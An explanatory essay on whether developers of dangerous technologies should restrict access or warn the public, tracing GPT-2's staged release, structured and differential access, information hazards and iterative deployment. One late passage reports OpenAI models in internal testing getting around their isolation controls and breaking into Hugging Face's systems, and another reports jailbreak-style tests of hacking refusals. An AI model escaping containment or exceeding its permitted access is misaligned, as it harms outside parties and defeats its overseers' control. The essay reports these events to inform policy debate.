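# Dangerous technologies: should developers restrict access or rely on public awareness?

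## What a developer can withhold, and what it can tell the public

The people who develop a technology are often the first to see how someone could do severe harm with it. They can respond with restriction, which means limiting who can use the technology or learn how it works. They can also adopt a public-awareness strategy, which means making the danger known and relying on informed people, institutions and voters to guard against it, instead of on limits to supply. Fields differ in how much they disclose. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe contrast computer-security researchers, who tend to publish the software flaws they find, at least after warning the company that can fix them, with people in biosecurity, cryptography and nuclear security, who keep more to themselves.

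AI researchers usually shared their trained systems with anyone who wanted them. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, declined to share one of its own, and the argument that followed raised most of the issues in the wider dispute over restricting access to dangerous technologies.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. On subjects that came up often in its training data, such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable, and the best stayed coherent for a page or more. It could do badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes repeated itself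 or described implausible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). So it published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that the public would have to become more sceptical of text it found online. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

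In May OpenAI settled on a policy of staged release, in which it would publish weaker versions first and stronger ones later while watching for misuse. It had released the model with 124 million parameters in February. It released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. (OpenAI's early announcements give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the episode, says the intervals were meant to give people time to weigh risks and benefits before the next size appeared. Meanwhile, four outside research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, Oregon and Texas, studied the full model under agreements with the company.

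Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, built their own version of OpenAI's model without waiting for its release. They and their colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and recreated the unreleased dataset by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to. Google supplied the computing, worth about $50,000. Their model scored about the same as OpenAI's on most of the standard test texts, and anyone could download it by the end of August 2019. The substitute dataset stayed in use longer than the model, and in early 2023 it was the most downloaded of some 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

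The restriction was not clearly pointless from the start. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and decided against releasing it. He then reported in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original. For about six months, plenty of people could have ended the restriction but chose not to, until two people who disagreed with that choice ended it.

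Many of their colleagues disagreed too. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. They thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. EFF, the American digital-rights group, objected that journalists had got hold of the full model before the research came out, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise", arguing that it slowed researchers down and provided no lasting safety.

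Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for full release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang thought a machine for deceiving people loses most of its power once they know about it, so its makers should spread that knowledge as widely as they can. The samples also didn't look dangerous to Zhang. In the best known, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. But Zhang disagreed with OpenAI less than the title suggests, accepting that a short delay between paper and code might be wise for the more dangerous systems of this kind and asking OpenAI to name a date. OpenAI promised no date at the outset and took nine months.

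When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported what it had learned. People surveyed by the Cornell group rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of ten, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version, so the last increase in size added little. The Middlebury group had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, the company had thought a working system would probably need to catch 99.9% or more. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it could not know of every threat.

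This last finding is hard to interpret. The staged release may have worked, GPT-2 may have been too clumsy to be worth misusing, or the misuse may have gone unseen. The Brown copy is weak evidence for the second explanation, because a model of the full size had been free to download for about two months by then and OpenAI still had little misuse to report.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, reviewed the episode five years later in *Import AI 375*. Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with far better systems released much later. The most disruptive use of language models, producing low-grade text for money, was not on the list. Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 provoked people into copying it, which is plausible but impossible to test. Much larger models were openly available by then, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted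 in *GPT-2 five years later*, and far stronger ones are now open to the public, many of them free to download. By January 2026, the cost of training a model of GPT-2's quality had fallen from about $43,000 to about $73, according to a calculation that Willison (2026) quoted.

### The danger, the method and the tool

OpenAI shared some of what it had on GPT-2 and withheld the rest, though critics often spoke as if it had either published the model or hidden it. It could do this because a developer in that position has several things it can share separately. The first is the fact that a danger exists, in this case that a machine can now write passable news stories by the thousand. The second is the method, meaning the design, data and settings from which a skilled person could build such a machine. The third is the working tool, which someone with no skill can use.

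Shevlane and Dafoe divide the material more finely, into basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and point out that each helps different people. Highly capable attackers gain little from a publication because they could have made the discovery themselves, and the least capable cannot apply it. Those in between gain the most, and an easy-to-use tool brings many more people into that group. This fits Clark's recollection that OpenAI had pictured a misuser about as capable as OpenAI, when few such misusers exist. Clark says the really annoying and disruptive uses spread when the technology acquired interfaces simple enough for anyone to use.

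In February 2019, OpenAI publicized the danger, published much of the method and withheld the tool. The two Brown students worked out the rest of the method and built the tool themselves with a borrowed codebase, a rebuilt dataset and $50,000 of computing, which is not much of a barrier. The barrier can be far higher for other technologies. Someone who has read how an atomic bomb works, for example, still lacks the uranium to build one.

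A developer can warn the public about a danger while restricting access to the tool, as OpenAI did in a single post. People still disagree about how much access the public needs for a warning to be useful. Zhang thought that a research announcement reaches only specialists, while a website full of invented faces, which somebody built from openly published code, reaches everyone. Cohen complained in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that people who wanted to detect machine-written text needed the model itself, because such models were the best detectors of their own output. On either view, making people aware of the danger requires releasing the tool, at least to some people. A developer who thinks a plain description is enough can release much less.

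Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that people can use the same thing for benefit and for harm. GPT-2 could help someone write a letter or run a phishing campaign. OpenAI released the detector so that researchers could study how to spot machine-written text, but conceded that forgers could also use it to get better at evading detection.

A related term, information hazard, means a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Accurate instructions for building a system that writes fake articles might count, and so might the news that such a system is possible, if it leads people who would misuse one to build it. The fake articles themselves, which OpenAI worried about, do not count because they are false.

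### From not building to open weights

A developer can restrict the tool itself in several ways, which the table below lists roughly from tightest to loosest. The last column covers only reversal from a looser restriction to a tighter one, because a developer who has withheld something can nearly always release it later.

| Choice | What outsiders get | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
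| Not building | Nothing, because there is no tool | There is nothing to take back |
| Secrecy | Nothing, and perhaps no news that the tool exists | There is nothing to take back unless it leaks |
| Vetted access | Use of the tool, for those whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Yes, if the tool stays on the developer's machines; no, if users hold copies |
| Structured access | Use through a service the developer controls, without the system itself | Yes, except for what users have already made or learned with it |
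| Staged release | Weaker versions first, stronger ones later | The developer can stop before the next stage but cannot recall versions that people have downloaded |
| Open weights | The trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and alter | No |

The order is only approximate. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, drew up a similar scale from systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, and treated whether to check users as a separate decision, which a developer can combine with a website, a programming interface or a download. How much control the developer keeps depends on the combination. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that in 2026 Anthropic gave only chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. A company that runs its model as a service can cut a customer off,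 but a developer that sends the weights to approved researchers cannot, and if one of them passes the file on, the developer will probably never find out who did. Solaiman still counts the approval process as a useful barrier, though an unreliable one.

Structured access also varies. A plain website lets visitors type something in and read the response. A programming interface lets researchers query a model in bulk and sometimes train it further, while the developer logs their activity and can slow them down. Patient users can still learn details of a closed system that the developer hasn't disclosed. EleutherAI, an outside group, worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running tests through the interface. Open-weight releases can also be partial. Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data, which makes the system easy to run but hard to reproduce from scratch.

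A staged release is a timetable, and whether the developer can reverse a stage depends on the form it takes. OpenAI released each stage of GPT-2 as a download, so it could not take any of them back. It could still stop before the next stage, and in August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plans for the full one. Stability AI lost that option with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It first ran the model on its own machines and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Every "yes" in the table assumes that the developer can keep its files safe.

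A developer may be able to switch off a tool after releasing it, but it cannot take back facts or methods once people have read them in a paper or a public warning.

### What the choice depends on

A text generator and a lethal virus call for different treatment because the answers to a few questions differ between them, and people who argue about restriction tend to disagree on those answers. One question is how soon attackers would get the technology anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. If they would have it within months, a restriction delays them only by months, and its value depends on what people do in that time.

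The offence-defence balance is whether a piece of knowledge or a tool helps attackers or defenders more. It depends largely on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. A public-awareness strategy also assumes that people who know about a danger can do something about it. For example, telling readers about machine-written news protects them only if knowing about it helps them judge the news better.

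If a rival is going to publish the same thing next month, one company's silence may achieve nothing, but that may not excuse the company from keeping silent. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that their framework covers only effects on security. Publication has other benefits, such as scientific progress and economic growth, and these could justify releasing something that helps attackers more than defenders.

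So far, developers have usually decided whether to restrict access, and they may keep a system closed for commercial reasons while describing the decision as caution. Solaiman found that large companies had moved towards closed systems since GPT-2, and sees a standing tension between limiting harm and concentrating power in the few organisations able to build such systems. Whether anyone else is better placed to decide, and on what evidence, is as disputed as the risks.

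## The case for restricting access

Most people who argue for restriction want developers to hold a technology back until they have shown that releasing it is safe, rather than keep everything secret permanently. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, takes this position on advanced AI in *Beyond the binary*. It thinks developers should publish a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be controlled, and that "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure" should not count as reasons. The centre acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but it warned against treating this as evidence of safety. OpenAI's critics in 2019, by contrast, expected the company to justify withholding its technology.

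In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that physicists before the Second World War were perhaps excusably naive if they assumed nothing very bad could come of their research. He argued that people who know about Hiroshima and Nagasaki lack that excuse, and that the same negligence in them would probably be a "culpable abrogation of moral responsibility". But he also thinks that in many cases the best response to hazardous knowledge is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because information brings such large benefits. Advocates of restriction therefore have to explain why a particular technology is an exception, and they usually point to the developer's responsibility for misuse and the difficulty of undoing a release.

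### Responsibility for other people's misuse

The ethical argument has four steps:

1. The developer can foresee that some people will use the technology to do severe harm.
2. It can prevent much of that harm at a modest cost.
3. Anyone who could cheaply prevent a severe harm, and goes ahead regardless, shares responsibility for it, even if someone else does the deed.
4. The victims never agreed to the risk. A volunteer in a drug trial accepts its dangers, but people who catch an engineered virus had no say in whether its designer published the recipe.

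The developer should therefore withhold at least the things that would help attackers most.

A common objection is that the misuser, not the maker, is to blame. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, quotes several scientists who held roughly this view. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, said that the use and misuse of knowledge "is the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American atomic bomb project, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

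Douglas answers by comparing scientists with manufacturers. Most people expect an arms company to consider what a customer might do with its weapons. They expect the same of a firm whose cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illegal drugs. Douglas accepts that these companies' obligation may be somewhat weaker because they do not intend the misuse and are not directly responsible for it, but most people think they still have one. People don't usually think that blaming the misuser leaves no blame for the maker, as the objection requires. If a shopkeeper sells petrol to a man who has just threatened to burn down a house, the shopkeeper bears some blame, and the arsonist is no less guilty.

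Professional bodies in biology have largely sided with Douglas. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the science academies of more than 60 countries endorsed a statement in 2005 that scientists should always consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work. The statement added that a good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* compares eight codes of conduct, many of which start from a duty to prevent or minimise harm from research, including harm from deliberate misuse by others. The ethicist Frida Kuhlau and colleagues, quoted in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, list more specific duties: not to publish or share sensitive information, to limit access to dangerous materials, and to report worrying activity.

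Members of a profession may not follow codes like these, even when the profession has endorsed them. Research in countries as varied as the United States, Kenya and Ukraine found that working life scientists knew little about the dual-use threats connected with their research, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. This is a problem for the first step of the argument, because developers who never look for misuse will not foresee it.

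Douglas argues that scientists have a duty to consider how their findings might be used, which is weaker than a duty to restrict access to them. Douglas says some uses are easy enough to predict, in reply to the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a piece of knowledge. A finding with a clear route to a weapon, and evidence that some group wants such a weapon, is more likely to help terrorists than a finding with neither. A government deciding whether to let companies sell arms to rebels in a civil war also faces great uncertainty, but few people would let it ignore how the rebels might use the arms. Douglas adds that scientists could reduce the burden of making such predictions by using rules of thumb or consulting a specialist agency.

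Douglas finds a different objection more promising. Scientists might pursue knowledge and leave governments or expert bodies to judge its uses, just as a defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves the court to reach a just verdict. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* gives another reason for this division, which is that scientists are prone to bias and error when they weigh the risks and benefits of research themselves. But the division excuses a developer only if somebody else is judging the uses. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations found no common standard for deciding which advanced AI models to open, so one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

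The second step is the most open to challenge, because a restriction that barely affects the developer may be a serious burden on other people. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) argues that greater risks justify stronger limits, because too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm and too much constrains research. The ethical argument is therefore strong for restricting something like the recipe for a lethal virus, which could kill many people and which few have a legitimate need to read. It is much weaker for a general-purpose text generator, which is likely to do less harm and could be useful to millions of people.

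### Keeping the choice open

One strategic reason to restrict access is that a decision to withhold a technology is much easier to reverse than a decision to publish it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that this is a serious problem when the technology's effects are hard to forecast. They often are, because they depend on things that change after release, such as what other technologies exist and how many people want to misuse this one.

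A delay preserves what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to decide later, when more is known. It can also give other people time to prepare. Douglas thinks that delays of months to years could plausibly be long enough to develop new regulations or defences. In January 2012, two research groups that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets agreed, along with other scientists, to stop such experiments for 60 days. Any of them could have broken the agreement, but it held for a year. The episode is good evidence that a small field can wait, but weaker evidence about whether anyone will use the time well.

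Sometimes it is best to hold back before building anything. Bostrom considers a country already far ahead of its enemies in military technology. If it can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons, inventing the next generation sooner will not lengthen its lead, and both sides will have more destructive weapons earlier.

However, delay usually postpones the benefits as well. Suppose a tool would bring benefits worth $10 million a year for ten years, but has a 20% chance of enabling attacks that cost $400 million in total. Releasing it now has an expected value of $20 million, which is $100 million in benefits minus 20% of $400 million. Now suppose the developer can instead wait a year, find out for certain whether the attacks are possible, and release the tool only if they are not. There is an 80% chance of nine years' benefits, worth $90 million, so the expected value of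 waiting is $72 million.

Waiting is clearly better here, but its value falls by $8 million for each extra year needed to get the answer. If the answer took more than seven and a half years, immediate release would have been better. Immediate release is also better if the chance of enabling the attacks is 2% instead of 20%, since it is then worth $92 million, compared with about $88 million for a one-year wait. If the wait produces neither new knowledge nor defences, the developer faces the original 20% risk a year later with only nine years of benefits left, and releasing the tool is worth $10 million instead of $20 million.

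Most of a restriction's value comes from what people do while it lasts. The delay harms people who would have benefited sooner, and they did not consent to it, just as victims of misuse do not consent to a release. If the tool would have helped find a new medicine, some of them may die waiting. The Centre for Future Generations therefore wants governments and developers to use the time to build public understanding and create institutions that can monitor and respond to misuse. It hopes that restricting access now will make it possible to release more capable models safely later.

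### Which information is hazardous

Before restricting information, a developer has to work out which part of it is dangerous. Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the form in which the information is transmitted, and three of these forms matter most in deciding what to withhold.

A data hazard is a risk from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared team needs, and once someone has demonstrated that such a bomb works, the team also knows that the effort is likely to pay off. An attention hazard is a risk from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public. Attackers have to search for effective methods among countless ways to do harm.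 If experts keep discussing the threat from engineered viruses, they may persuade attackers that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons.

A developer can reduce a data hazard by withholding the details, and can still describe the danger in public. Withholding the details doesn't help much with an idea hazard, because the announcement that something is possible may do the damage. With an attention hazard, even a warning that contains nothing new can do harm. The case for restriction is therefore easiest to make for data, especially data that few people could work out for themselves and few have a good reason to want.

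Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. An enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into it. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Jack Clark similarly suspected that OpenAI encouraged people to copy GPT-2 by withholding it. A developer may therefore do better to leave out a dangerous detail quietly than to announce that it is withholding one. Bostrom's categories of hazards help a developer find risks, but he does not estimate how common or serious the hazards are, so the categories don't show that a given risk outweighs the benefits of publishing.

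### Lending the tool without giving it away

Withholding details is a poor way to separate good uses from bad ones. Shevlane argues that there is "no sweet spot" at which someone knows enough about a dual-use technology to do only good with it, because anyone who knows enough to use it can also misuse it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate any replies, harmless or offensive, unless they found substitute code online, which let them generate both.

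Structured access avoids this problem because users get the tool without the information needed to rebuild it. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose, and which of its capabilities they can reach. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building a copy to get around the use controls. Developers need the second set because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to do something the developer deliberately left out.

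OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. OpenAI kept the models on hardware that its customers could not reach, and approved users sent text to them through a website or a programming interface. This let the company do several things that it could not have done with a published model:

- **Monitor.** OpenAI could see how customers were using the models and check whether they were following its rules.
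- **Refuse.** OpenAI allowed uses that it considered generally safe, such as picking out keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case.
- **Limit.** A developer can cap the number of queries, which also makes it harder for users to train an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Withdraw.** A developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, or remove a capability that turns out to be harmful.

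Such controls also exist for technologies other than language models. Google offered a face-recognition service that identified only a particular set of celebrities, and it limited who could use the service. Some laboratories that make custom DNA screen orders to prevent anyone from using the service to build a biological weapon.

A developer can also relax the controls. OpenAI originally did not want outside companies to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, although it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. In November 2022 it released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI could loosen its rules when it chose because it had never given the models away. It also made that choice alone, and critics object to structured access partly because it concentrates such power in developers.

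Shevlane concedes that structured access works much less well when the software runs on the user's own machine. A self-driving car, for instance, cannot depend on a constant internet connection, so its software has to be on board, where the developer has less control over what the owner does with it. Many university laboratories also lack the infrastructure to run a model as a service, so Shevlane suggests a shared platform that would host models for them. Structured access limits outside researchers' ability to inspect a model, but they could send the developer a program that analyses it and receive the results.

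Shevlane does not consider GPT-2's staged release a form of structured access. The smaller models were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer that controls access can offer differential access, which means giving a capability to defenders earlier or more fully than to everyone else. Advocates have developed the idea in detail for AI tools that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They complain that developers tend to ask what attackers could do with such a tool, but not whether important defenders could use it safely. Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example of such a tool under restricted access.

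The advocates describe three levels of restriction, with no sharp boundaries between them. Under "promote access", the developer spreads a lower-risk capability widely, perhaps as open weights, and may pay or help particular defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access", which suits medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities, the developer sorts users into tiers. A major operating-system maker might get the full model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm might be able to write code that demonstrates a flaw, but not plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get a version that blocks both kinds of request. "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack like a well-funded state. Only a few defenders get direct access, but the developer can still help others by warning them about flaws or running simulated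 attacks on their systems.

To decide how tightly to restrict access, a developer first measures what the model can do. One suggested scale, based on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model is rated by its highest score, so one that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then decides what it wants to protect, such as widely used open-source software. Next it rates possible users on how securely they could handle the tool and how much other people depend on them. More capable models generally call for tighter access and users who can handle them more securely. The scale measures ability rather than risk because forecasting harm would require detailed knowledge of attackers, their costs and the available defences, which developers mostly don't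 have.

One proposed scheme, at the "manage access" level, would let independent security researchers use restricted features. These researchers often write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show a flaw is real. The exploits help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but criminals can build them into malicious software. If a developer blocks requests for such exploits for everyone, it also stops researchers who are trying to make software safer. The scheme instead blocks the requests for most users with a filter and lets researchers apply for an exemption, for example through a university or a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. The developer checks who they are, makes them log in securely whenever they use the restricted features, and keeps detailed records in case someone steals their credentials.

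The scheme could reach tens of thousands of people, far more than a developer could supervise closely. It also depends on a filter that recognises dangerous requests and is hard for users to trick. Developers may hesitate to take part if they fear liability for what researchers do. Advocates therefore suggest that governments offer legal protection to developers that stay within an agreed range of capabilities and keep suitable safeguards.

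The same advocates admit that restrictions cannot fully stop adversaries from getting similar capabilities. Attackers can use open models that are only slightly behind the best ones, steal an advanced model, or build their own, as Chinese intelligence services might. If defenders have nothing comparable when that happens, they will be more exposed than before, which the advocates call an "offensive overhang". The chosen defenders also become attractive targets for anyone who wants to steal access.

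Restricted access may also fail to reach the organisations that need help most. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are already frequent targets, and many cannot afford even basic security tools or the staff to run them. Advocates of restriction would therefore give priority to software suppliers and security companies, whose work protects many customers at once. A hospital should benefit if its supplier finds and fixes a flaw, but only once the hospital has installed the update.

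## The case for telling the public and sharing the technology

People who argue for disclosure want developers to share different things. Those who believe the public has a right to know want developers to describe the danger. OpenAI has argued that society adapts to AI by using each new system. Under this approach, people can use the tool while the company keeps the model itself. Security researchers who publish software flaws reveal methods, and defenders of open weights want everyone to have their own copy of the tool. A developer can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

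### The right to know about a danger

The people a dangerous technology could harm have not consented to the risk. This is part of the ethical case for restricting access, but it is also a reason to tell them about the danger. They cannot accept a risk, refuse it or vote against whoever imposes it unless they know it exists. A developer that hides both a tool and its danger may reduce the risk, but the public is still exposed to whatever remains from theft, accidents or a rival's copy.

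Governments already apply this principle to some industrial hazards. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release. Residents have a right to this information even if it doesn't make them safer. Doctors likewise tell patients about untreatable diseases, because patients may want to plan ahead.

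OpenAI gave a warning of this kind on 7 August 2026. It said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", a rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, and it said it was sharing the news to be transparent.

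Most people who read that announcement could do little about it. They could press politicians to act, but that takes time and works only if some government has power over the source of the danger. A warning without a remedy may respect people's rights and still leave them frightened and no safer. The right to know is a good reason to warn people, but it is not evidence that the warning will protect them.

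A warning can also draw attention to a weapon. In a memo of April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then began a small anthrax programme, which never produced a usable weapon. The memo shows that the attention hazard Bostrom describes is real, though one failed programme is weak evidence of how often warnings do such harm.

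Telling people about a danger is also different from giving them the means to cause harm. People who live near a chemical plant are entitled to know what is in its tanks, but not to have the chemicals. Even information can be too useful to an attacker to share freely. In 1999, after the FBI warned that terrorists might use chemical companies' worst-case accident scenarios to choose targets, Congress kept most of the detail off the internet. Residents could still read the scenarios in government reading rooms and take notes, but could not make copies.

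### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's main argument for release is that it lets both the company and society learn about the technology gradually. Under its policy of iterative deployment, the company releases each new generation of its models, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, argues that planning in private is difficult because "most expert predictions have been wrong so far", and that a company that releases a very powerful system all at once has only one chance to get it right. Releasing a series of smaller improvements, it argues, gives institutions time to understand the technology and write rules for it, and lets people work out what they want from it "while the stakes are relatively low".

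OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasted this policy with the company's treatment of GPT-2, a weak system it had handled with great caution because it expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump. By 2025 it expected a long series of increasingly useful systems instead, and on that view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the argument in *Our principles* (2026), writing that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". He called the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry".

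OpenAI held back the finished GPT-2 model while it released weaker versions. Under iterative deployment, it instead releases successive generations of models to the public, usually soon after finishing each one. OpenAI runs most of these models as services, so the policy combines wide use with structured access and does not directly support publishing weights.

The argument works only if the steps are small, people have time to adjust between them, and society can recover from whatever goes wrong at each one. Society could recover from a wave of machine-written spam, but not from a pandemic started with a model's help. OpenAI has always allowed for exceptions. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it listed alternatives to general release, including giving access only to trusted users, or releasing things an AI had made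 instead of the AI. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also considers whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could spread too fast for society to adapt in the "normal way".

In 2026 OpenAI still followed iterative deployment for most uses of its models, but it made a growing exception for hacking. In February it began a trial of vetted access for people who defend computer systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In May it offered its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to approved defenders of critical infrastructure. The highest tier of approved users would get a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

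In a later accident during internal tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Releasing models in small steps does not protect against harm that a model does before its release.

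In response, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and would at first open the model's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders.

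Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the general public, with those abilities restricted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The public had known for 27 days that such a model might be coming. That was long enough for OpenAI to strengthen its own safeguards, but a hospital or water utility could hardly have replaced its old software that quickly. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring.

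In October, Altman still defended broad access, arguing that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). But on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Such limits would restrict what developers build, as well as who can use it. Iterative deployment remains OpenAI's default, but the company no longer considers it enough for its most dangerous capabilities.

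### Secrecy and unfixed flaws

The argument for disclosure in computer security goes back to a rule about military codes. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, wrote that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, the short piece of information that unlocks a particular message, should need to stay secret. When thousands of soldiers use a system, the enemy will eventually capture a copy of it. An army can't easily replace the whole system, but it can change a key in minutes.

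Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, has applied Kerckhoffs's principle to security in general. He argues that every secret a system depends on is a place where it can fail, so designers should depend on as few secrets as possible, especially ones hard to change. If a design doesn't need to be secret, its makers can publish it and let outsiders look for mistakes.

Schneier used similar reasoning in 2007 to defend full disclosure, the practice of publishing the details of security flaws. When researchers reported flaws only to the software's maker, he wrote, companies often ignored them. Customers didn't know about the flaws, so companies had little reason to fix them until publication made delay embarrassing. Secrecy also protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves, and neither the company nor its customers can check that. Locksmiths had the same argument in the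 1850s, after the American Alfred Hobbs picked some of Britain's most trusted locks. Critics complained that Hobbs was teaching burglars, and his defenders replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew plenty.

This argument is strong when someone can fix the flaw but has neglected it, and much weaker when no fix exists. A software company can send out a correction within days, but nobody can do the same for the human immune system, so publishing the design of a lethal virus would put no useful pressure on anyone. Even when a fix exists, many machines run software that their owners rarely or never update. Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume their enemies know how a system works, but it doesn't follow that designers should help those enemies.

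Making a technology public does not guarantee that anyone will find its flaws. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, according to *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier's website. Both projects publish their code, so anyone could have looked for those bugs.

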